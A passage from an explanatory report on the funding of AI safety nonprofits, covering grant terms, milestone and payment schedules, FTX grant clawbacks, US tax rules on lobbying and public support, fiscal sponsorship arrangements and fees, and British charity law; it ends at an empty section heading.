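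An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, used to administer the AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, has run the fund directly since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund's grant terms do not appear to be public either.

### Termination and repayment

Either side can end a DSIT grant without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice, and the recipient then returns any unspent money. If the recipient defaults, DSIT can give it 30 days to repay everything it has received, and can pursue the sum as a civil debt. Defaults include an employee bringing the department into disrepute and progress that DSIT considers unsatisfactory. If DSIT thinks the problem can be fixed, it must first give the recipient a reasonable chance to fix it.

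The agreement also has a dispute procedure, under which disagreements go to named contacts and then to a formal meeting. The procedure doesn't cover disputes about DSIT's right to withhold money or terminate. A recipient who disagrees about a milestone can rely only on a general promise to settle disputes in good faith, or go to court.

Tallinn's letter has no clause on termination or repayment. A grantee would still break the contract by spending the money on something other than its agreed purpose, but would owe nothing if its experiments failed. The letter also requires the grantee to cover any claims against Tallinn or his company that arise from the grantee's operations, which could be expensive if someone sued.

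Funders can sometimes change the terms after the recipient has signed. UKRI can vary its standard terms at any time, the new version applies to existing grants, and recipients must normally absorb the extra cost. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), the company could post new terms on the programme's website, and participants were responsible for checking for them. OpenAI could also end a grant immediately if it decided that someone's participation exposed OpenAI "or anyone else" to liability or harm, and research on attacking computer systems nearly always carries some risk of that kind.

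### General support and restricted grants

A general support grant omits most of these clauses, so the recipient can change its research, hire an accountant or save the money. Coefficient asks grantees to return unspent money from restricted grants, "as opposed to general support". The Mott Foundation, a US funder outside AI, asks recipients of general support for their financial statements and a summary of their main activities, according to its *Reports FAQs*. Its project grantees must account for what the money achieved and how spending compared with the approved budget.

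General support can be paid in stages. *Private Foundation Grantmaking* (Chaney and Tsadick, 2025) includes a sample general support agreement that pays the money in three instalments. Restricted grants aren't always burdensome either. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research, says in *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) that it has found gifts, which need only a simple letter, better for both sides than grants with clauses on intellectual property and indemnity.

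Grant databases give a rough idea of what safety groups receive. One page of the list that Coefficient kept when it was called Open Philanthropy has ten grants, seven of them for work on AI or other catastrophic risks. Two of the seven were for general support. The Center for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI policy, received $3 million over two years, and FABRIC received $582,000 as an "exit grant", about one year's money to ease the end of funding. Together they made up just over half of the $7 million given through the seven grants. The other five paid for specific work, such as a fellowship or a benchmark, and lasted two years where the entry gave a term.

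Seven grants are too few to generalise from, but they suggest one reason why some were restricted and others gave general support. Several of the restricted grants paid for AI work at institutions that also do other things, such as a German university. General support would also have paid for the institutions' other work. A restriction is better evidence of how much a funder trusts a recipient when the recipient works only on AI safety.

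Coefficient's larger grants seem to last two or three years. FAR.AI's ran for three years and the latest one to Redwood for two. Small groups can't count on grants that long, partly because their funders may not last. In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund could not offer grants that ran beyond August of that year. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* has since announced that the fund is closing. Its parent, EA Funds, has opened a Transformative AI Fund with a similar scope.

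### A disputed milestone

Suppose a group has $100,000 of its own and spends $50,000 a month, nearly all on salaries. A funder has promised it $600,000 for the year, half on 1 January and half on 1 July. The July payment depends on the group releasing ten test models by the end of June. The group releases ten, but the funder thinks four of them are so alike that they count as one, and it holds the payment while it decides whether to pay.

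| Date | Cash if the funder withholds the July payment | Cash if it gave $600,000 of general support on 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| 30 June | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 31 July | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| 31 August | $0 | $300,000 |

The group can pay its staff for July and August. The director has less time than that, because she should give people at least a month's notice and the best of them will start looking for jobs as soon as they hear. She can't easily replace the money. A typical Coefficient investigation takes one to three months, approval takes another week or two, and the median US nonprofit waited 22 days for payment in 2024, so even the quickest case would use up the two months.

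Being right about the models would hardly help the group, because even if it were certain to win the argument by October, it would have no staff left by then. Training three more models might cost $25,000 of staff time in July, much less than winning the argument would cost. The milestone would then be a binding requirement on the group's research, since the group would spend weeks on models that it thinks add nothing.

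If the grant were general support paid in advance, the group would have eight months of pay left at the end of June. The funder might be just as unhappy with the models, but it would have to wait until the renewal to act on its objections. By then the group could have answered the criticism or found other money.

A funder could keep milestones and still avoid most of this harm. For example, it could set the milestone at the end of March and pay on 1 April. If a dispute arose, the group would then have $250,000, or five months of pay, and the funder would still control half the grant.

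Monthly payment in arrears would be harder for this group. The January and February salaries would use up its entire reserve. It would submit its January claim by mid-February, and if DSIT took more than about two weeks to approve the claim and then its full 30 days to pay, the group would miss the March payroll. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* promises to cover 100% of eligible costs, but savings are not a cost, so the group could not use the grant to build a bigger reserve.

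### Evidence from other nonprofits

The best-known studies of reporting and restriction cover US nonprofits in general. Project Streamline, a joint effort by associations of grantmakers and nonprofits, drew on surveys and interviews for *Drowning in Paperwork, Distracted from Purpose* (2008). It found that funders asked for similar information in different formats and often required as much paperwork for small grants as for large ones. It urged funders to consider the "net grant", the amount left after the cost of winning and administering the grant.

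Coefficient says a typical investigation takes around 20 hours of the applicant's time. At $100 an hour, that is $2,000, which is 0.2% of a $1 million grant but nearly 6% of a $35,000 one. Small grants may get a lighter process, so the 6% figure could be too high.

*In Search of Impact* (2006), a report by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, used survey answers from nearly 20,000 grantees of 163 foundations. Grantees who received general support rated their foundation's impact on their organisation only slightly higher than other grantees did, but ratings were clearly higher when the support was also large and lasted several years. The center's *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (2020) found that only about one in eight grants in its data was multiyear general support, although foundation leaders mostly thought well of it.

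Foundations presumably give their largest unrestricted grants to the organisations they trust most, so some of the difference in ratings is due to selection. The ratings also came from grant recipients, who have an obvious reason to prefer money with fewer conditions. None of these studies measured whether the work improved.

The findings on paperwork probably apply least to Coefficient's grantees, because Coefficient requires so little of it, and better to groups that combine grants from several small funders. The finding about grant size and length fits the cash-flow example, because three months of general support would leave the group nearly as exposed as a milestone does.

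### Why funders use milestones

Research often fails, and a funder that has paid everything in advance can't move the money to something better. A milestone requires both sides to review the project on an agreed date. This can help the recipient too, because a team that has spent six months on an idea may need an outside reason to admit it isn't working.

Milestones also make it easier for funders to risk money on unknown groups. Comparing $600,000 in halves with $600,000 at once assumes that the funder would offer both. A new group with no track record may otherwise be offered only $300,000 with nothing promised afterwards, in which case the conditional second half is a gain. Public funders have even less choice about setting conditions. DSIT spends tax money, and the National Audit Office can inspect how its recipients used it.

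These arguments are stronger for some milestones than for others. A milestone to "release ten models" rewards a group for finishing what it predicted. If the milestone were instead to report by June whether probes still work on larger models, and why, the group could meet it with a negative answer, and the funder could still judge whether it did the experiments. The wording is easy to change, and the new version would remove much of the incentive to pursue a dead end, though the group would need to believe that a negative answer wouldn't count against its renewal.

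### When the funder's creditors want the money

Grantees can lose money they have already received even if the agreement has no repayment clause. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his cryptocurrency exchange, committed well over $100 million in 2022, some of it to AI safety. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November.

US bankruptcy law lets the people running a bankrupt estate sue to recover payments the debtor made in the two years before the filing. They can do this if the debtor meant to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got less than reasonably equivalent value. A donor usually gets nothing of equivalent value for a gift. A recipient who acted in good faith may keep the money only to the extent that it gave value for it, so an honest grantee may still have to return a grant. The grant agreement's terms don't bind the creditors, who never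 signed it.

The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In 2023 FTX's new managers asked the bankruptcy court to help them get records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022.

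Payment in advance wouldn't have protected the invented group if its donor had gone bankrupt on 31 March and the estate had claimed everything the group had received. With general support in advance, the group would have held $550,000 against a claim for $600,000. On the half-yearly schedule, it would have held $250,000 against a claim for $300,000. In both cases it would have been $50,000 short, with nothing left for April's salaries. A larger reserve from other donors would have covered the gap, but restricted grants rarely let a group build one.

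## Tax-exempt status: limits on lobbying and on reliance on one donor

US nonprofits must follow tax law regardless of their grant agreements. Most US AI safety nonprofits have status under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code or operate under a fiscal sponsor that has it. They pay no tax on most of their income, and their donors can deduct gifts. In return, they must meet conditions that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces.

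To qualify for tax-exempt status, an organisation must work for charitable, scientific, educational or certain other purposes. Its profits may not go to insiders, it may not support or oppose candidates for public office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of what it does.

Every 501(c)(3) organisation is either a public charity or a private foundation. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test*, a guide from an association of donors, describes private foundations as organisations that get most of their money from one or a few sources. Good Ventures is a private foundation. The IRS requires any organisation that fits none of its categories of public charity to file a private foundation's tax return, so foundation status is the default.

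A nonprofit has good reasons to avoid the default status of private foundation. Private foundations pay tax on their investment income and on anything they spend on lobbying, and other foundations must supervise grants to them more closely. To keep public charity status instead, most safety nonprofits must limit their lobbying and get their funding from enough different sources.

### What counts as lobbying

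The legal definition of lobbying is much narrower than the everyday one. The current rules are in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, part of the US Code of Federal Regulations. Direct lobbying is a communication with legislators, their staff or officials who help to write legislation. It must refer to specific legislation and express a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is aimed at the public. It must meet the same two conditions and also encourage people to act, for example by giving them a legislator's phone number.

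The examples in the regulations concern day care, electrical wiring and pollution, but they carry over to AI fairly easily.

| What a safety group does | Is it lobbying? | Closest example in the regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an agency draft rules for an AI law that has already passed | No | Proposed rules for licensing day care |
| Gives a legislator a paper on AI risk that takes no view on any bill | No | A paper on a state's environmental problems |
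| Testifies against a bill on its own initiative | Yes, direct | Written testimony to a congressional committee |
| Publishes an article praising a bill, without urging readers to do anything | No | An article on tax incentives for saving |
| Writes a testing standard, then asks states to make it law | Only the cost of asking | A safety code for electrical wiring |

Urging the Commerce Department to tighten controls on chip exports isn't lobbying under these rules either, unless the group is trying to influence legislation.

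A report that backs a pending bill can fall outside the definition of lobbying if it qualifies as nonpartisan analysis. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) allows such a report to argue for a position if it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. In one example, a study of a pesticide qualifies even though it concludes that a Senate bill to ban the pesticide is much needed and names the undecided senators on the committee. It would not qualify if it also said that readers should write to those senators. A "fact sheet" that left out the contrary experiments would not qualify either.

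Advice to a committee or other official body doesn't count as lobbying if that body requested it in writing. A phone call from a senator's staff doesn't qualify, and neither does a letter from one senator. A policy researcher may therefore ask a friendly staffer to get the committee chair to send a letter first, which is close to a formality because the advice is the same either way.

A report can become grassroots lobbying because of how it is used later. Suppose a group sends a one-sided report on a bill to 50 people, and two months later mails it to 10,000 with a letter urging them to contact their senators. The cost of the report then counts as grassroots lobbying, along with the cost of the letter. Only report costs from the six months before the mailing count, and a group can usually avoid the problem by distributing a balanced report widely before campaigning on it.

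### How much lobbying a charity may do

By default, a public charity must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of its activities, but no statute sets a numerical limit. The IRS considers all the circumstances, including spending and the time of staff and volunteers. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Under the Insubstantial Part Test* (2021), a guide from an association of advocacy groups, cites a 1950s federal court decision that used a figure of 5% of time and effort. That figure is a rule of thumb, and a charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its exemption. It then owes a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who approved the spending knowing it would likely end the exemption can owe another 5%.

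Most public charities can instead choose a formula by filing a short form with the IRS, a choice called the 501(h) election. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the formula limits lobbying spending to 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million. The Code of Federal Regulations limits grassroots lobbying to a quarter of the charity's overall lobbying limit.

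A charity that spends $5 million a year may spend up to $400,000 on lobbying, the sum of $100,000, $75,000, $50,000 and $175,000 from the four steps. Up to $100,000 of that may go to grassroots lobbying.

| Yearly spending | Lobbying limit | Grassroots limit | Lobbying limit as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | $175,000 | $43,750 | 17.5% |
| $5M | $400,000 | $100,000 | 8% |
| $17M | $1M | $250,000 | 5.9% |
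| $35M | $1M | $250,000 | 2.9% |

Congress set the $1 million ceiling in 1976 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The ceiling was still in force in June 2026, according to the law firm Venable's guide *Lobbying* (2026). A charity that spends more than $20 million has less room to lobby under the election than under the 5% rule of thumb. The election still offers certainty, and its formula counts only money, so unpaid lobbying by volunteers does not count toward the limit.

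The penalties are also milder. If the $5 million charity spent $500,000 on lobbying in one year, it would owe 25% of the amount over its limit, or $25,000. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying over four years exceeded its limits by more than 50%, according to the regulation reproduced on FindLaw, a legal reference site. If its budget stayed the same, that would mean spending more than $600,000 a year on average.

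These limits don't constrain most safety nonprofits. A technical lab whose director visits Congress twice a year will spend a few thousand dollars on lobbying. The limits matter to groups that exist to get laws passed, and to large ones that might want to run a national campaign. Charities report their lobbying on a public schedule to their annual return, so outsiders could check how close each group comes to its limit.

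### Why foundations are more cautious than the law requires

A private foundation that spends its own money on lobbying pays a 20% tax on the amount. The same tax applies to a grant that the foundation earmarks for lobbying, meaning it has agreed, in writing or orally, that the grantee will use the money that way. Without such an agreement, a foundation has two safe ways to fund a charity that lobbies.

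The first is general support. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it lobbies a state legislature on mental health. The foundation gives it an unrestricted grant, the charity spends the money on lobbying, and the foundation owes no tax on the grant.

The second is a project grant no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget. In an example from the Treasury's rules, a project costs $200,000, of which $20,000 is for lobbying. The foundation can give up to $180,000 without making a taxable payment. If it gives $200,000, it has made a taxable payment of $20,000. The foundation may rely on the budget the charity sends it unless it has reason to doubt the figures.

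In a grant that runs for several years, the foundation can't keep relying on the charity's budget once it knows the charity has overspent on lobbying. In another example, a charity budgets half of a $100,000-a-year project for lobbying, and a foundation promises it $40,000 a year. The charity spends $90,000 on lobbying in the first year. The foundation's first payment is still not taxable. But if the foundation learns of the overspending, pays the second instalment anyway and the charity does the same again, $30,000 of that $40,000 is taxable. A foundation that learns of such overspending from a grantee's report therefore has a clear reason to stop paying.

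Neither way requires the foundation to forbid lobbying, but Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) says that many funders ban it in project grants because they fear that the IRS will regard the money as earmarked for lobbying. The ban is a contract term, so it binds a grantee even where tax law would have allowed the spending. The *lobbying overview for private foundations* from Adler & Colvin, a law firm for nonprofits, points out that a foundation can instead state that it has not earmarked the grant for lobbying, which leaves the grantee free to lobby.

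For a policy group, the wording of its grant letters may therefore matter more than the 501(h) limit. Suppose the $5 million charity gets $4.9 million in project grants that forbid lobbying. The law allows it to spend $400,000 on lobbying, but only $100,000 of its money can be used that way. If the grants were for general support, it could spend the full $400,000. The same clause would have little practical effect in a grant for interpretability research.

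Public charities that make grants have more freedom to fund lobbying than private foundations do. A public charity may earmark a grant for lobbying, although the grant then counts towards the charity's own lobbying limit. Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* (2021) covers both kinds of funder.

### Separate lobbying arms

An organisation that wants to lobby without these limits can set up a second body under section 501(c)(4), which covers groups that promote social welfare. A 501(c)(4) organisation pays no tax on most of its income and may make lobbying its main activity. It may also work in election campaigns, as long as that isn't its primary activity. Donors can't deduct their gifts to it.

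The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has an Action Fund, which in 2024 co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) group that lobbies on AI policy, is the sister organisation of the Center for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(3).

The arrangement requires the two bodies to have separate boards and accounts, and staff who work for both must record their hours so that the charity doesn't pay for the other body's lobbying. A group with two policy staff would gain little from it, since a charity with a $2 million annual budget may already spend $250,000 of it on lobbying.

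The two bodies often share a leader, a name and a set of opinions, but their money is separate. If a private foundation gives to a 501(c)(4) group, the grant agreement must expressly prohibit lobbying, as Adler & Colvin explain. The 501(c)(4) arm's lobbying therefore depends on individuals, companies and other funders who don't need a tax deduction. Even if a foundation funds a safety group's research generously, the group's lobbying arm can have little money, and the arm's funders may have different priorities from the foundation.

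### One dominant donor

The public support test measures how widely a charity draws its money. Most charities that rely on donations must get at least a third of their support from the public or, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, at least 10% plus other evidence that they are publicly supported. Support from US government bodies counts in full, but gifts from a private donor, whether a person, a company or a foundation, count only up to 2% of the charity's total support. That limit applies to the combined gifts of a donor, close relatives and companies that they largely own.

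Suppose a research group has received $4 million over five years, $3 million from one private foundation and $1 million from many small donors. Only $80,000 of the foundation's money, 2% of the group's total, counts as public support. That brings public support to $1,080,000, or 27% of the total, so the group fails the main test and must use the 10% fallback.

The result depends heavily on who formally makes the grant.

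| Who gives the $3 million | How much counts | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| A private foundation | $80,000 | 27% |
| A public charity, from money it controls | $3,000,000 | 100% |
| A public charity, passing on money that its donor earmarked for the group | $80,000 | 27% |
| A private foundation, as an "unusual grant" | Left out of both totals | Up to 100% of the remaining $1 million |

The second and third rows follow from the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), which exempts grants from publicly supported charities from the 2% cap unless a donor expressly or impliedly earmarked the money. The fourth row covers gifts of unexpected size that a charity attracts because the public supports it. A grant that a foundation renews every two years would have trouble qualifying.

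This matters for Coefficient's grantees because Good Ventures is a private foundation, but the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pays some of the grants that Coefficient recommends, is a public charity. A $3 million grant recommended by Coefficient might count as $80,000 if Good Ventures paid it, or as $3 million if the community foundation did. Some money reaches charities through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants. Charities have generally counted these grants in full, but in 2017 the IRS said it was considering a rule that would treat them, for this test, as gifts from the donor.

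Adding more large donors raises public support only slightly. If three unrelated foundations had each given $1 million, only $240,000 of their $3 million would count, and public support would be 31%, still short of a third. A group with no small donors would need seventeen equal private funders to pass the main test and five to reach the fallback's 10% minimum. But a single foundation can supply up to about 69% of a group's support under the main test, and about 92% under the fallback, if everyone else's gifts count in full.

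Whether a gift counts as small depends on the charity's size. If all of Redwood's roughly $35 million a year from Coefficient came from a private foundation, Redwood would need about $16 million a year from others to pass the main test. Gifts of up to about $1 million a year from any one donor would count in full. Wealthy employees of AI companies are likely donors on that scale, and their gifts would help Redwood pass.

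### The five-year window and the fallback

The IRS applies the public support test to the current year and the previous four combined. A group that passes also qualifies for the following year, which gives it time to find other donors. In its first five years, a new group need only show that it can reasonably expect to pass, and it can use its results from those years to qualify for its sixth. Many safety nonprofits are young enough that the test does not bind them yet.

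An established charity that fails both tests for two years in a row becomes a private foundation. For the second year, the change mainly affects its tax return and the tax on its investment income. After that, all the rules for private foundations apply, including the tax on lobbying, and funders have to follow the stricter procedures for grants to organizations that aren't public charities.

To use the fallback, the group in the example would need a continuous programme for attracting more public or government support, though the regulations allow a young organisation to approach only the few people most likely to provide seed money. A charity can also strengthen its case with a board of experts or community leaders who represent the public instead of the donors, or with a record of regularly publishing widely used scholarly studies, which suits a research group well. It doesn't need every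 kind of evidence, and a group with 27% public or government support needs less than one with 11%.

These factors could affect governance. A group that depends on one funder and has a board filled with that funder's friends has a legal reason to replace some of them with outside experts. It might also hire a fundraiser. Or it might keep its board, have the same large grant sent through a public charity, and pass with 100% public support. That last course fits Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations that comply formally without changing how they work, because the group would satisfy a test of broad support while relying on one adviser for three-quarters of its money.

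A foundation can normally rely on the IRS's letter confirming that a group is a public charity, but not if it knew of or was responsible for the act that cost the group that status. To protect itself, the foundation can ask the group for a signed statement, with five years of financial figures, that the new grant won't cost it that status. The statement is extra work for the group's accountant, and the need for it may lead the foundation to make a smaller grant.

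### Nonprofits and companies

The same tests make it hard for a charity to rely on fees. Income from work that carries out a charity's purpose doesn't count as support under the one-third test above, and a charity that depends almost entirely on such income can't use that test at all. IRS's *EO operational requirements* describes a second test in which these fees do count, but only up to $5,000 or 1% of total support from any one customer, whichever is greater. If a nonprofit earned all of its income by testing models for five AI companies that each paid the same amount, its public support would be 5%, and it would become a private foundation.

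An evaluator that sells its services can therefore either rely on grants or become a company. A company can also sell shares to investors, which a charity can't. But a charity can't simply convert, because its assets must stay in charitable use. Instead, it usually sets up a company or sells its work to one at a fair price.

OpenAI is the best-known case. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a company that could take investment, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and on attracting staff. Ought, a nonprofit that worked on using AI to support human reasoning, spun out its research assistant Elicit in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. Elicit raised $9 million from investors.

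Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, started in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor and has since become a public benefit corporation. It now develops tools for monitoring AI agents alongside its research. Customers can pay for such tools and investors can fund them, so Apollo probably made the change to raise money for growth, with escaping the tax rules at most a side benefit.

Three people who had worked at Epoch AI founded Mechanize in April 2025 to sell simulated workplaces and training data for AI agents, with the stated aim of automating all work. People sometimes describe the company as a spin-out of Epoch, which itself stayed a nonprofit. Tax status played no visible part in the decision to found Mechanize, which drew criticism from people who had seen Epoch's research as a contribution to safety.

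These cases give little evidence that tax law drives safety groups to become companies. The stated reasons concern capital, staff and products. The fee rules may still have a small effect, because they remove the middle option of a public charity funded mainly by contracts with a few large companies.

### British charities

Charity law in England and Wales has no equivalent of the 2% cap or the one-third test. A charity can get nearly all its money from one donor. Its regulator, the Charity Commission, is more concerned with whether the trustees make their own decisions.

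There is no numerical limit on lobbying either. A charity may campaign to change the law if that helps it achieve its charitable purpose, but campaigning can't be the reason it exists, and it may never support a political party. In 1981 a court held that a trust set up by Amnesty International was not charitable because its main purposes were political. Amnesty has both a charity and a non-charitable company, much like the American pairs. Whether a safety group in London can be a charity therefore depends mainly on the purpose stated in its founding documents, and a group whose purpose is to get a particular AI law passed probably can't be one.

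### Technical research

These rules have almost no effect on what a technical group studies. The lobbying limits and the public support test would apply in the same way if the four interpretability researchers trained models to hide their skills, published probes that fail, or gave up on probes, because the IRS doesn't assess whether a line of research is promising.

The Treasury's definition of scientific research excludes activities that normally accompany commercial operations, such as the ordinary testing of products. Checking an unreleased model for its developer could resemble such testing. "Testing for public safety" is a separate purpose in section 501(c)(3), but donors can't deduct gifts to an organisation that exists only for that purpose. An evaluator has a stronger case that it does scientific research if it develops new methods and makes its results public than if it tests models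 to order and a confidentiality clause keeps the findings inside the company.

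## Working under a fiscal sponsor

A new safety group usually isn't a charity yet. It may have a plan and an interested funder, but no legal entity, payroll or IRS letter recognising it as tax-exempt. Many such groups start under a fiscal sponsor, an existing tax-exempt organisation that receives and controls money on their behalf.

A US private foundation can pay such a group directly, but it owes tax on the grant unless it takes on "expenditure responsibility". The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* lists the steps. The foundation must look into the group's history and managers before it pays. An officer of the group must sign a promise that the group will repay money not spent on the grant's purpose, report every year, open its books to the foundation and spend none of the grant on lobbying. The foundation then reports the grant to the IRS. If it misses any of the three main duties (checking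 the spending, getting reports and reporting to the IRS), the grant becomes taxable. In one ruling, a foundation that left a grant off its annual return failed the reporting requirement even though it later corrected the omission, because the correction came after the deadline.

Many foundations go through this process regularly, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's guide *Can a Private Foundation Make Grants to Organizations Other Than Public Charities?*, but others would rather not. Ashgro, a sponsor that specialises in AI safety, says in its *FAQs* that some foundations and donor-advised funds pay only public charities. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, independent researchers and early-stage organisations have to find a sponsor before a donor-advised fund can pay them. So the need for a sponsor comes mostly from funders' policies, which the tax rules encourage.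 A policy group has a further reason to use one, because the promise not to lobby doesn't apply to a foundation's general support for a public charity.

### Two models

Lawyers label the types of sponsorship with letters, following a handbook by Gregory Colvin. In Model A, according to *The Models*, a summary of the handbook, the project has no legal existence of its own. The sponsor employs the staff, pays the bills and takes on the liability. In Model C, the project is a separate legal entity, and the sponsor receives donations and passes them on to it as grants.

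| | Model A: project inside the sponsor | Model C: grant to a separate entity |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs contracts and employs staff | The sponsor | The project |
| Who holds the money | The sponsor, until it pays a bill | The sponsor, until it makes a grant |
| Who owns the results | The sponsor, unless they agree otherwise | Usually the project, though the agreement can share ownership |
| Who answers a lawsuit over the work | The sponsor | The project |
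| What the sponsor can stop | The project itself | Its own payments |

If the four interpretability researchers joined a sponsor under Model A, the sponsor would sign their cloud computing contract and would also have to sign any agreement giving them access to an AI company's unreleased model. The models they trained to hide a skill might also belong to the sponsor. Superbloom (2026), a sponsor outside AI safety, states that it owns a project's intellectual property unless a written agreement provides otherwise. The researchers should settle ownership before they start, while the sponsor still wants their business.

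The sponsor could even replace the four founders and continue the project. The founders can leave at any time, but they can't take the project's money with them. In practice, agreements usually let either side end the arrangement on notice, and the remaining money goes to another charity that will take the project.

Under Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, a good example of a regranting contract, the recipient signs before Manifund's charity has decided to pay, and the charity can still refuse if the project doesn't fit its mission. Afterwards the recipient needs written agreement to make any substantive change, and must send a report every six months if asked. The charity can stop paying and reclaim any unspent money if progress is unsatisfactory, or if the recipient stops work for any reason. The recipient covers claims arising from the project.

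Manifund requires recipients to make the findings of funded research public, under reasonable procedures that it may set, and to give it a permanent licence to publish them. Someone who had agreed to keep an AI company's test results secret would break one agreement or the other by using Manifund's money for those tests, unless Manifund allowed an exception.

### Why the sponsor has to keep control

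A donor can deduct a gift to a charity but not a gift to three researchers. Donors could avoid this rule by having a charity forward their money to whomever they choose. To prevent this, the IRS asks who decides how to spend the money.

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966) concerned an American charity that raised money for projects run by a foreign one. Donors could deduct their gifts because the American board reviewed each project first, required accounts, and could withdraw its approval and spend the money on other charitable work. It also refused gifts earmarked so that they had to go to the foreign charity. *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968) applied similar conditions to a charity's own exemption. A charity could keep it while funding groups without exempt status if it limited the money to specific projects that served its own purposes, kept discretion over the funds and had records of the spending.

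A sponsor that passes on money without enough control over it can lose its tax exemption, and every project inside the sponsor would lose that status too. According to a summary of the IRS's *Determination Letter 201511033* (2015), the IRS revoked the exemption of a charity that sent money to a foreign school network. It did so mainly because too much of the charity's activity served private or non-charitable interests, and found as a secondary matter that the charity had been a conduit without enough control. The letter isn't a precedent, and the charity had other problems.

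Petit writes in *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship*, an explanation for the law firm Adler & Colvin, that legally the sponsor "is in the driver's seat." Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that also sponsors other groups, tells prospective projects that founders keep their autonomy and decision-making authority. Both can be true, since a sponsor may leave every ordinary decision to the founder as long as it can overrule her. But her autonomy then depends on the sponsor's restraint, and no sponsor can sign away the power to intervene.

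Most of a fiscal sponsor's control over a project is probably paperwork. In its *Legal notes*, Manifold, the company linked to Manifund, concludes that its staff can't just ask themselves whether a project is charitable, and that someone has to document the answer. It suggests that whoever approves a project leave a comment explaining why it passes. This takes a few minutes per grant and would rarely change the decision.

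### Fees and the cost of independence

NYLPI's *Nonprofit Toolkit* (2020), a guide from a New York public interest law group, says sponsors generally charge no more than 10% of donations. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* lists fees starting at 14%. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* lists a fee of about 7% for projects that spend at least $100,000 a year. The Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund* describes a general sponsor with 600 projects and a minimum budget of $30,000. Manifund's *Ways to give* says Manifund may keep up to 5% of donations to its regranting programme.

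| Sponsor | Published rate | Cost on $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | From 14% | $210,000 or more |
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% of revenue | $75,000–$150,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | About $105,000 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 6% of deposits | $90,000 |
| Manifund | Up to 5% of donations | Up to $75,000 |

Sponsors provide different services for these rates. Rethink Priorities can run a project's hiring rounds, employ its staff in many countries and support visa applications (it counts 32 successes). Convergence Analysis pays the staff and does the bookkeeping but leaves recruitment to the project. Manifund's agreement explicitly creates no employment relationship, so the recipient still has to arrange payroll.

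The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) charges nothing, but it serves university researchers, as the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes, and they remain employed by their universities. Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 towards this programme so that BERI could take a larger group in 2024. BERI selects among applicants, so a team can't count on getting help.

For a group with $1.5 million a year, independence could be cheaper than a 14% sponsorship fee. The application for tax-exempt status cost only $600 in 2025, according to the unofficial guide *Instructions for IRS Form 1023*. The main cost is staff. If an operations manager costs $110,000 with benefits, and bookkeeping, insurance, an audit and legal advice cost another $40,000, the group would spend $150,000 a year, which is $60,000 less than at 14% and $45,000 more than at 7%. On these assumptions, independence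 becomes cheaper than a 14% fee once the budget passes about $1.07 million, and cheaper than a 7% fee at about $2.14 million. A group paying 7% may still need its own part-time administrator, which would lower the second figure.

The wait for tax-exempt status matters more for a group that has researchers ready to start. In early 2026 the IRS was deciding 80% of full applications within 191 days. A shorter form takes about three weeks, but only very small organisations can use it. A group that spends $1.5 million a year would do about $785,000 of work in 191 days. A sponsor would charge about $110,000 for that period at 14%, or $55,000 at 7%, and the group might think either fee worth paying to keep its staff from taking other jobs.

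The IRS's *Applying for exemption* allows a faster review if losing a pending grant would damage the organisation's ability to keep operating. The request should name the funder, the amount and the date on which the money will go elsewhere, so a helpful funder can strengthen it by setting a deadline. The IRS can still refuse. A foundation willing to take expenditure responsibility can make a grant without waiting for the exemption letter.

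Nonprofits may also have to wait for a fiscal sponsor. Convergence Analysis promises an answer within two weeks of a first call, but in 2024 Rethink Priorities said in its *Special Projects Expression of Interest* that it didn't expect the programme to have room for new projects before about late September.

### Apollo, METR and Effective Ventures

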